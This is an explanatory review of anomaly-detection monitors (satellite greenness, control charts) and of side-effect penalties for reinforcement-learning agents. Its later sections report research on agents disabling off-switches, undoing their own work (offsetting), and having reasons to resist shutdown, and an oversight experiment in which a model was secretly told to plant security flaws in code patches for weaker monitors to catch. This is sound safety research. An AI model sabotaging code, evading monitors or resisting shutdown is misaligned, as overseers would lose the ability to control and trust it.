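# Detecting events by learning what change to expect when nothing is wrong

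## How a monitor separates events from ordinary change

Most monitored systems change constantly, even when nothing is wrong. Forests change colour with the seasons, electricity demand rises every morning, and an office network carries more traffic on Monday than on Sunday. A monitor has to distinguish a fire, a fault or a break-in from these ordinary changes, which are far more frequent and often larger. In one family of methods, a model learns how the system changes when nothing is wrong and uses this to predict the next observation. Any difference between the prediction and the actual observation is a possible sign of trouble. Researchers usually classify these methods as anomaly detection. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) lists uses that include detecting card fraud, network intrusion and disease outbreaks, and making deep-learning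 systems safer in medicine and driving.

### A hillside seen from space

Suppose a satellite photographs a wooded hillside once a month. A program calculates one greenness value for each image, the normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI), which is (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red). Leaves reflect near-infrared light and absorb red, so dense foliage has a high NDVI and bare ground a low one. Over the past five years, the hillside's NDVI has averaged 0.78 in June, 0.80 in July, 0.78 in August, 0.70 in September, 0.55 in October and 0.42 in November. This July, loggers fell part of the wood, and the NDVI is 0.66.

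A monitor that compares each image with last month's measures a drop in greenness of 0.12 since June. An alarm set at 0.10 would catch the felling, but it would also go off every October, when greenness falls by 0.15, and every November. Raising the threshold to 0.16 would stop the autumn alarms but miss the felling.

A monitor that predicts the usual greenness for the date can separate events from seasonal change. If it predicts 0.80 in July and the reading is 0.66, the gap suggests an event. A reading of 0.54 in October is normal because the prediction is 0.55, however far greenness has fallen since September.

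The felling is an *event*, a change that someone would want to know about. Leaf fall is *uneventful change*, which is part of ordinary operation, as daily cycles and routine work are elsewhere. The five years of earlier images, which the forester assumes contain no fires or fellings, make up the *normal-operation set*. The *expected-change model* is built from these images and predicts the next observation on the assumption that nothing unusual happens. Here the model is a table of monthly averages, but in current work it is more often a neural network. The monitor compares the observation with the model's prediction, which is called the *baseline*. Studies of an agent's side effects often use an inaction baseline instead, which is the state the world would have reached had the agent done nothing.

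The *residual* is the observation minus the prediction, here 0.66 − 0.80 = −0.14. Whether that is unusual depends on how much the value varies between ordinary Julys. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the observation after the felling is seven standard deviations below the prediction. This −7 is a simple *surprise score*, a number that expresses how improbable the observation is under the expected-change model. The *threshold* is the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. If the threshold is −3 and the residuals are normally distributed, an undisturbed hillside would set off a false alarm about once in 740 images.

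The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the baseline: last month, the same month in earlier years, or some other forecast.
2. Collect a normal-operation set.
3. Fit the expected-change model to it.
4. Compute the residual for each new observation and convert it into a surprise score.
5. Decide whether one high score is enough, or whether evidence has to build up over several observations.
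6. Set the threshold, and test it on data that contain known events.
7. Raise an alarm when the score or the accumulated evidence reaches the threshold, and refit the model as ordinary operation itself shifts.

*SHAZAM* (Garske, Heidler and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor very similar to the hillside one. The monitor uses a small neural network, trained on two or more years of satellite images without major hazards, to redraw a typical image of the region as it should look on any day of the year. The surprise score measures the structural difference between the redrawn image and the real one. The threshold also varies with the time of year, because some seasons are harder to predict, such as when the first snow settles in a slightly different pattern each year.

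In Sequoia National Park in California, where the hazards were wildfires and extreme or out-of-season snow, the monitor flagged 77.5% of the hazardous images. A rival method that compares each image with the previous three flagged about 10%. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit of the seasonal forecast, because much of the rival's failure came from its fixed threshold. Over the full range of possible thresholds, the rival was better than the monitor at ranking hazardous images above ordinary ones. When Garske and colleagues gave their own monitor a fixed threshold, its F1 score, which combines the share of hazards caught with the share of alarms that were right, fell from 0.77 to 0.38. Knowing how much error to expect at each time of year seems to have mattered at least as much as the forecast.

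Even a same-season comparison can leave some ordinary change unexplained. In *A Two-Stage Cascade for Near-Real-Time Forest Anomaly Detection*, Seint, Chhatkuli and Atwood (2026) monitor tropical forest with radar, which works through cloud. They compare each patch with an image taken from the same orbit within ten days of the same calendar date, and divide the difference by the baseline patch's standard deviation. Felled canopy weakens the radar echo, but so do bursts of wet-season moisture, which can be predicted only roughly from the date. These bursts kept causing false alarms until the team added a second check, a neural network trained on stable forest.

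### Why the model learns ordinary behaviour

The forester could instead collect pictures of fires and fellings and train a program to recognise them. Ruff and colleagues explain that this tends to fail because events are too rare to supply many pictures, the data are usually unlabelled, and events vary too much for any collection to cover them all. A program trained only on fires, for example, may miss a landslide.

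Ordinary behaviour is plentiful, and it occupies a fairly small part of the range of possible observations. Ruff and colleagues call this the concentration assumption. Let p⁺(x) be the probability density of an observation x in ordinary operation. An anomaly is any x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold. For the hillside, the density also depends on the date t, so it becomes p⁺(x | t). This definition doesn't describe the events themselves, so one monitor can respond to a fire, a flood or something nobody had thought of.

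The case for learning normal change is weaker where many labelled examples exist. *Operational Change Detection for Geographical Information* (Gonthier, 2025), a review for mapping agencies, still rates deep networks trained on labelled changes as the best at comparing images, although changes are so scarce that these networks have too little training data. It also finds no established method for modelling every stable state of a landscape. Learning normality also requires normal-operation data that is free of events. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) points out that real datasets often contain events that nobody noticed.

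### Unusual is not the same as harmful

A surprise score measures only how improbable an observed change is. The monitor has no information about whether its cause matters to anyone.

Garske and colleagues tested their monitor on 105 images of Lismore, a flood-prone Australian town. The monitor flagged all 24 images that showed a flood or its aftermath, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. It also flagged roughly 55 of the other 81 images, because the land had changed in ordinary ways as people put up buildings and changed how they used their fields.

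Better forecasts can't fully remove this difficulty, because what counts as an event depends on the user. Gonthier notes that the same alteration can require a map update for one user and be irrelevant to another. A planning officer would want to find a new barn that a flood warden could ignore. Improbable observations can also be worthless, such as measurement errors, or welcome. Ruff and colleagues give the example of cancer patients who survive for a very long time.

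Harm can also look like ordinary change. If the loggers had come in November, after leaf fall, the greenness reading might hardly have changed, and the monitor would have had nothing to flag until the spring leaves failed to appear. Slow damage can go undetected in any season. If thinning lowers greenness by 0.03, the score stays at −1.5 and never reaches −3.

To cut false alarms, Seint and colleagues tried requiring flags in several consecutive images before issuing an alert. But selective logging, which removes a few trees at a time, lowered the score gradually, and as moisture and viewing conditions varied, the score crossed the threshold in some images but not others. A rule strict enough to remove isolated noise also removed these cases, so the team went back to judging each image separately. Their field visits in Malawi confirmed clearing at places the monitor had flagged, but visits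 to flagged places cannot show how much logging it missed.

### Three kinds of departure

The hillside can depart from expectation in quite different ways. Each of the lower rows of this table shows one possible summer.

| Greenness | June | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Single odd point | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
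| Odd only in context | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Lasting shift | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The August value of 0.05 is a *point anomaly*. A value that low is abnormal for the hillside at any time of year, so a crude rule such as "flag anything below 0.3" would find it. The likely cause is a cloud or a faulty sensor.

A reading of 0.55 is normal in October but is a *contextual anomaly* in July. No fixed limit can separate the two, so the model has to account for the date. In July, caterpillars may have stripped the trees, which then grew new leaves. *COMET* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection in time series, gives the example of processor use that is normal at peak hours but at midnight may point to an unauthorised program.

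In the last row, every value from July onwards is 0.14 below expectation. Most of these values would be normal in some other month, and after July the felled hillside fades at the usual rate, so a month-to-month comparison can detect the felling only in July. The residuals against the date stay at −0.14 for as long as the trees are missing. The moment when such a shift begins is called a *change-point*.

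Many authors use a different third category, the collective anomaly, which is a run of observations that is odd as a sequence even if each one looks normal. The term can cover both passing and permanent changes. Chen and Wu (2025), in *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series*, distinguish collective anomalies, after which the process soon returns to its earlier behaviour, from change-points, after which it does not. For example, a traffic accident disturbs travel demand temporarily, while new infrastructure can change it permanently. The two may look identical at first, so a monitor has to wait for more data to tell them apart.

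The spacing of the data also affects how well a monitor can separate events from ordinary change. Chen and Wu simulated a series with a short disturbance between times 52 and 57 and a lasting shift at time 98. Averaging the series over blocks of five or ten observations smoothed away much of the disturbance and made the abrupt shift look gradual.

*Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) follows 114 small forest plots in Myanmar from July 2015 to January 2020, using NDVI and a short-wave infrared band. The monitor has to find clearings even though short-lived interference makes some readings untrustworthy. Analysts determined when the trees came down by searching sharper commercial images.

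### Where the idea came from

The industrial version dates from 16 May 1924, when Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories wrote a memo with a sketch of what is now called a control chart, according to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. The memo proposed a form of inspection report that would show whether changes in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reproduces its text. Shewhart published the idea in *Quality Control Charts* (1926) and developed it at length in a 1931 book.

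A manufacturer cannot make every telephone part identical, so the fraction of defective parts inevitably varies from month to month. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) calls a process controlled when we can predict from past experience, at least within limits, how it will vary. He attributes variation inside the limits to chance. A point outside them suggests an "assignable cause", which an engineer can find and remove.

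Shewhart's data show why the limits have to come from a model of ordinary variation. For one type of apparatus, the fraction defective was 0.0301 in May and 0.0280 in October, both outside the limits. For a second type, it was 0.0303 in February, which was within the limits. Inspectors had examined 498 pieces of the first type that May but only 99 of the second that February, and small samples vary more by chance. Limits set three standard deviations above the average, calculated for the average monthly sample size, are about 0.025 for the first type and 0.033 for the second.

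Shewhart thought that only results could justify such limits. Across about thirty telephone items, the average share of defective parts fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% in 1926 as engineers traced the causes of points outside the limits. Shewhart acknowledged that this evidence was one-sided. It showed that engineers could find causes for points outside the limits, but not whether points inside the limits also had causes to find.

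The other origin is research on the eye. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to be alike, and Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs (1982), in *Predictive coding*, proposed that cells early in the visual pathway exploit this similarity. The circuit predicts the signal at a point and transmits only what the prediction missed. Engineers already used this method to compress signals, as *Automatic Adaptation to Fast Input Changes in a Time-Invariant Neural Circuit* explains, and it suits nerve cells because they can convey only a limited range of values. The scheme was meant to transmit signals efficiently and has no threshold or alarm. Researchers have not settled whether it is the right account of the retina. *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* contrasts efficient compression with the hypothesis that the retina picks out features of the present scene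 that help predict the next one.

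## Choosing what the world is compared with

The forester's monitor can show that the hillside is unusual for July, but not why. Suppose a forestry robot clears a firebreak in the same month that a storm blows down trees. The reading is again 0.66, a residual of −0.14. If the storm alone would have lowered the reading to 0.70, the robot accounts for only −0.04 of that residual. A robot can also have a large effect without producing any residual. If it waters the trees through a drought, it might hold the reading at the expected 0.80 when greenness would otherwise have fallen to 0.70.

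Judging whether a change is unusual requires a different baseline from judging whether an agent caused it. A monitor can detect unusual changes by comparing the world with a seasonal forecast or with past data, either frozen or updated over time. To judge what an agent caused, it needs an inaction baseline, which is the world as it would have been without the agent's actions. Nobody can observe that world, so someone has to simulate or estimate it.

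### A penalty for changing the world

Most work on the causal question comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A designer might reward an agent for carrying a box across a room and forget about the vase in its path. Nobody can list everything the agent should leave alone, so some researchers subtract from the reward a general penalty for changing the world.

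Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split this penalty into two choices, a baseline state s′ and a measure d of how far the actual state s is from it. At every step the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a few steps. The same agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, because it can't earn the large reward any other way.

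Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done everything it did up to the previous step, and then nothing in place of its latest action.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced stepwise inaction to remove a perverse incentive that the inaction baseline creates.

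### Sushi and vases on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues show the differences in gridworlds, which are small games played on a grid of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent's task is to reach a goal square. In another, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. In a third, which tests for delayed harm, the agent puts a vase on the belt.

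| Case | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is about to eat the sushi | The agent takes the sushi away | The agent leaves it alone | The agent leaves it alone |
| The agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase | The vase stays safe | The agent collects the reward, then puts the vase back | The vase stays safe |
| The agent puts a vase on the belt | Penalty once the vase breaks | Penalty once the vase breaks | No penalty for the breakage, unless the agent simulates the future |

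If the baseline is the starting state, in which the sushi is uneaten, the agent can reduce its penalty by stopping anyone from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. Turner and colleagues point out that the same baseline would penalise an agent for the movement of a clock's hands.

The inaction baseline solves the sushi problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the vase would also have broken without the agent, so once the agent rescues it, the world differs from the baseline at every later step and the penalty keeps accumulating. The agent does best by collecting the reward and then returning the vase to the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*.

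Stepwise inaction penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it. After the rescue, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so a safe vase becomes the new baseline and the agent would receive another penalty for putting it back.

This constant updating hides delayed harm. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on the latest step, so the baseline already includes the breakage.

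The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing more. The program compares a rollout from the state after the action with one from the stepwise baseline. The vase breaks in the first and survives in the second, so the agent receives the penalty as soon as it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all future steps, giving less weight to distant ones.

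### Measuring the distance from the baseline

An agent could be penalised according to how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps from x to y, the maximum is over everything the agent could do, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state one step away has reachability 0.99, a state a hundred steps away has about 0.37, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The simplest penalty, *unreachability*, is 1 − R(s; s′). It equals 1 whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred, because neither can be undone.

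*Relative reachability* measures how many options the agent has lost:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| possible states x. For example, a room with two vases, each either whole or broken, has four possible states. If the agent can break vases but not mend them, it can reach all four states while both vases are whole, two after breaking one, and only one after breaking both. With γ = 1, the penalty is therefore 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both.

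The measure still reflects the amount of damage only roughly. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first raises the measure by 0.5, and breaking the other ninety-nine raises it by slightly less than 0.5 in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about.

*Attainable utility* replaces states with goals. For a set 𝓡 of reward functions, let V_r(s) be the most reward the agent could collect from state s if r were its only goal. The distance is

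d(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) Σ_r |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

Turner and colleagues build this into a method called *attainable utility preservation*. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal perfectly. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, they replace the task reward R with

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Q_i(s, ∅)

The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards, and λ has the same role as β. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour, so the goals don't have to involve vases or people. They infer that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. For instance, pushing a crate into a corner makes it harder to achieve every goal that requires the crate to be somewhere else.

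Relative reachability counts only losses, whereas attainable utility also counts gains. Penalising gains matters if people want to switch the agent off. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the off-switch increases what the agent could achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

The off-switch example also shows how much a rollout can change the penalty. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1. A rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing ends in shutdown, so the penalty becomes 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used.

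### Results in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with every combination of baseline and distance measure, and scored the desired behaviour 1 and the undesired behaviour 0. On the sushi task, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting state as baseline, while the other two baselines gave scores close to 1. On the vase task, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline because the agent put the vase back. With the stepwise inaction baseline, every distance measure performed well on the vase task.

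An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so these two worlds mainly test for harm that the penalty itself causes. A third world shows the benefit of a penalty, because the quickest route to the goal pushes a box irretrievably into a corner. There the agent with no penalty scored 0, as did agents with the unreachability penalty, with every baseline. Agents with the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties scored nearly 1.

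The scores are a best case because Krakovna and colleagues chose the β for each world that gave the highest score on a measure of good behaviour that the agent never saw. A designer who has not foreseen a side effect could not tune the penalty this way.

Turner and colleagues changed one feature of attainable utility preservation at a time and tested each version in five gridworlds. The table shows which versions produced the side effect.

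| Version | Traps a crate | Bumps a person | Disables the off-switch | Undoes a rescue | Blocks a person's pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | No | No | No |
| Starting state | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The two teams agree about interference and offsetting but not about the off-switch. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone. The penalty's weight, λ, may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used a λ of 0.67 and report that their starting-state agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights as high as 300.

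If the penalty weight λ is above 1, the agent never finishes its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty fraction is then exactly 1, so finishing a task worth 1 gives a net reward of 1 − λ, which is negative.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving with the stepwise baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans add in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same flaw if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

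A baseline of "keep following the road" would help, but it has to be written specifically for driving. Lindner and colleagues think a baseline should represent safe behaviour, and they consider how to design one for tasks that need continuous control an open problem. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues instead use the baseline to represent what happens by default, however bad, so that the agent isn't held responsible for outcomes it did not cause.

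The right view depends on the use. An investigator who wants to know what the agent caused needs the true default, even if that is a crash. A penalty meant to guide a car's driving needs a better standard than a crash, since almost any driving looks good by comparison.

Rollouts can mislead in a similar way. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the simulation, the agent does nothing after jumping, so it can't prepare to land, and the penalty includes a fall that would never happen. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

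In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the no-agent world to judge outcomes rather than to train an agent. They define the *baseline value* as the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and call any performance below it detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase can perform below the baseline without causing a catastrophe, so they add a lower reference point, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. An outcome is more catastrophic the further its value falls from the baseline towards that lower point.

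### Damage already in motion

Stepwise inaction with rollouts can still fail when a task requires an action that will cause harm unless the agent later prevents it. In an example from the future-tasks paper, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty when it opens the door. That penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the baseline also includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. The ordinary inaction baseline does give it a reason, because in that baseline the door is still closed and the vase is intact.

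Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is useful. Krakovna and colleagues therefore go back to starting the baseline at the beginning of the task. Their *future-tasks method* rewards the agent for keeping later tasks possible. Let Nᵢ(s) be the number of steps the agent needs to reach goal i from state s. Each goal is worth γ to the power Nᵢ(s), and the extra reward is proportional to the average of these values over all goals. Breaking a vase reduces this reward, since the agent might later need the vase for flowers.

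On its own, this reward would lead the agent to take the sushi, because some future goals involve sushi. The method therefore also follows a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing, from the start of the task to a state s′. Each goal is now worth

γ to the power max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))

so the agent gets no credit for reaching a goal sooner than it could have from s′. If the person has eaten the sushi in s′, the agent could never reach the sushi from there, and that goal is worth nothing whatever the agent does.

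Krakovna and colleagues also define interference formally. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, any policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does. If nothing in the world happens by chance, no policy can do so under the future-tasks method, because the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′) is never smaller than Nᵢ(s′). In such a world, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

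In the gridworlds, an agent using the exact version of the method took the sushi once per episode without a baseline policy and never with one. It caused no side effects in the three other worlds where the exact version could run, including one where it had to collect two coins without jamming boxes against the walls. With three coins, the exact version ran out of memory, and an agent using a neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

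The team chose the largest β that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or at least 90% of it with the neural network. These results are more useful to a designer because β can be chosen this way without knowing the side effects in advance.

Running the baseline from the start brings back the agent that rescues a vase and then returns it to the belt. The proposed remedy, described in an appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, is to pay the agent for every moment the vase remains whole, rather than once for lifting it off. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

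- A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough for it to ignore side effects of the finished state.
- Many tasks have no clear point of completion.
- An agent that continues to earn reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

The age of a change also matters. Naiff and Goel (*Low-impact agency*, 2023) warn that reversing something an agent did long ago could cause severe harm, because people may have made plans that depend on it. They suggest that a baseline covering a limited period might be a reasonable compromise. An agent would then have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to undo work from a year ago.

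### Where the counterfactual comes from

All of these methods except the starting-state baseline need to know what would have happened without some action. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what doing nothing leads to. For the future-tasks method, the agent learned this by standing still, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had not tried standing still. The results were similar, but a gridworld is small enough for an agent to try this almost everywhere.

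The comparison is harder when events depend on chance. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives the example of a person who walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the person is going to knock the vase over, and otherwise should not break it. Averaging over both possibilities does not distinguish these cases. The agent's world has to be compared with one in which chance events turn out the same way, and it is unclear how to do that outside a simulator.

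Lindner and colleagues recommend almost the opposite for chaotic environments. They would compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, averaged over all other disturbances. In a chaotic environment any movement can eventually change the weather, so a comparison with one specific alternative history will show large differences whatever the agent does. A heavy penalty on those differences stops the agent from acting, and if the penalty is light, real damage is lost among irrelevant changes. The proposal develops an earlier idea of Armstrong and Levinstein, and Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021. Averaging removes the irrelevant differences, but it also removes the information needed to tell whether the agent or the visitor broke this particular vase.

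SafeLife is a harder test than the conveyor belts. Its levels are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells survive, spread or die by fixed rules even if the agent stands still. Comparing the world with its starting state would therefore count these changes as the agent's side effects. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single randomly generated auxiliary goal. The agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

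### Adjusting the penalty while the agent works

Attainable utility preservation leaves designers with two practical problems. They have to compute how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal, and they have to choose λ without knowing how much harm a given value will allow. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) changes both parts of the method.

They replace the auxiliary goals with *overseers*, which can be anything that gives an action a numerical score, such as a small language model reviewing code. The penalty for an action a is

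Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The system takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is the main agent's own rating of the action. After each action it adjusts λ:

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the harm rate the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, so λ settles where about one action in twenty does harm.

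Overman and Bayati prove that after t steps the average harm exceeds α by at most an amount proportional to 1/t, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action never does harm, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it, and that the system learns after each step whether harm occurred. Noisy or delayed reports of harm weaken the guarantee.

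The experiment used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the least thorough patch was the baseline action. Half the time, on average, the model had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four random files from the project.

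| Setting | Patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but that is little evidence of how well the overseers spotted flaws. A program could ignore the overseers and pick at random, using the most thorough patch for 9% of issues and the baseline patch for the rest. By the rates in the table, about 5% of its patches would contain a planted flaw, and it would solve about 13.5% of the issues. With the overseers, the system solved 14.3%, or two or three more issues out of 300. Most of the safety came from using weaker patches and from the system being told each time whether the chosen patch was sabotaged.

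The feedback was more clearly useful when conditions changed. Overman and Bayati raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through a run. Against a target of 5%, their method let through 6.1% during the high-risk period, while a majority vote of the overseers with an adjustable threshold let through 18.2%.

They also tried the method on text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tests whether agents behave unethically to score points. In *Pendragon Rising*, with a target of 10%, the violation rate fell from 30.0% to 8.2% and the agent kept 76% of its reward. These games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was whichever action Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged to involve the fewest violations. The method therefore started with a judgement about which actions were harmful, whereas the earlier penalties were designed to work without one.

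Overman and Bayati compared their adjustable penalty with a fixed λ in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The rates of harmful steps were nearly equal, about 22.5% with the fixed penalty and 22.9% with the adjustable one, but the agent earned more reward with the adjustable penalty, 70 against 62. In sample runs of 70 steps per season, the agent with the adjustable penalty harmed 61 animals in summer, compared with 88 under the fixed penalty, and 55 in winter, compared with 19. Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm a good trade because the agent explored more. Over both seasons, however, it harmed 116 animals, compared with 107 under the fixed penalty. The controller counted the steps on which any animal was harmed, not the number of animals. Overman and Bayati say that a method built to control a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare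 catastrophes, and they recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

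## Fitting a model of expected change

The forester's expected-change model is a table of monthly averages. This works because the example has one clear image every month for five years. Real images arrive on irregular dates, with gaps where clouds hid the ground, and most monitoring systems track far more than one number. Researchers have four main ways to learn ordinary change from such data: a seasonal curve, a forecaster of the next observation, a network that reconstructs normal data, and predictive coding, which comes from brain research.

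### A seasonal curve

On a second hillside the trees stand further apart and the readings are noisier. Greenness peaks at 0.70 in July and falls to 0.35 in January. A wave that repeats once a year describes this:

expected greenness = 0.525 + 0.175 · cos(2π(m − 7)/12)

Here m is the number of the month. A program doesn't know the date of the peak in advance, so it fits a cosine and a sine together, and their relative sizes fix the date. The same curve then reads

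expected greenness = 0.525 − 0.152 · cos(2πm/12) − 0.088 · sin(2πm/12)

The program chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals over the normal-operation set. It can add a straight-line trend for a wood that is slowly thickening. The standard deviation of the residuals is the curve's typical error, here 0.05.

Suppose the satellite measures 0.40 in July. The residual is 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30, which is six times the size of the typical error. The same reading in January gives a residual of +0.05, which is unremarkable because it is only as large as the typical error.

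Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous monitoring of land disturbance based on Landsat time series*, use such curves in a method called COLD. For each pixel and each of five colour bands, they predict the reflectance on day x as

a₀ + c·x + Σₖ [aₖ cos(2πkx/T) + bₖ sin(2πkx/T)], for k = 1, 2, 3

where T is 365.25 days and c is the trend. The waves for k = 2 and 3 repeat two and three times a year, which lets the curve rise quickly in spring and fall slowly in autumn.

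COLD confirms a disturbance only after six consecutive clear images depart from the curve in roughly the same direction. At a site with 20 clear images a year, about three months pass between the first and the sixth. On plots across the United States that were not used to calibrate it, COLD missed 27% of disturbances, and 28% of the disturbances it reported were false. A detection at the wrong time counted as both a miss and a false report.

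BFAST, short for "Break detection For Additive Season and Trend", originally searched finished records for past changes. Verbesselt, Zeileis and Herold (2011), in *Near Real-Time Disturbance Detection in Terrestrial Ecosystems Using Satellite Image Time Series*, adapted it to incoming images. They fit a trend and three waves to a stable stretch of history, then follow a moving sum of the latest residuals:

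MO = (sum of the last h residuals) / (σ√n)

Here σ is the typical error and n is the number of images in the stable history. The monitor reports a break when the sum leaves a band that an undisturbed series has a 5% chance of leaving.

In one simulation, the noise was 0.05 and greenness dropped by 0.3, as on the second hillside in July. The stable history covered three and a half years at 23 images a year, or about 80 in total, so each residual of −0.30 moves the sum by about −0.67. According to the BFAST project page, the method detected this disturbance after three images, about a month after the first one.

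In simulations, Verbesselt and colleagues found that the size of the seasonal swing did not affect the chance of detection, as expected when the seasonal curve fits well. The noise left after fitting mattered most. In Somalia, the method detected the effects of the 2010–11 drought on vegetation by early 2011. It could detect only severe losses in the regions where greenness varies most from year to year.

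### Forecasting the next observation

A forecaster predicts each observation from those just before it, so training examples can be taken directly from the data. The program predicts the next observation from a run of past ones, measures the error, adjusts the model to reduce it, and repeats this throughout the normal-operation set. Garske and colleagues describe ANDT, a neural network for drone video that predicts each frame from the previous six. It flags a frame if the prediction error is more than one standard deviation above the average error in training.

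A model that forecasts from only recent readings soon stops detecting a lasting change, much like the month-to-month comparison on the first hillside. If it adds the usual monthly change to the last reading, its error is 0.14 in the month of the felling and zero in the month after.

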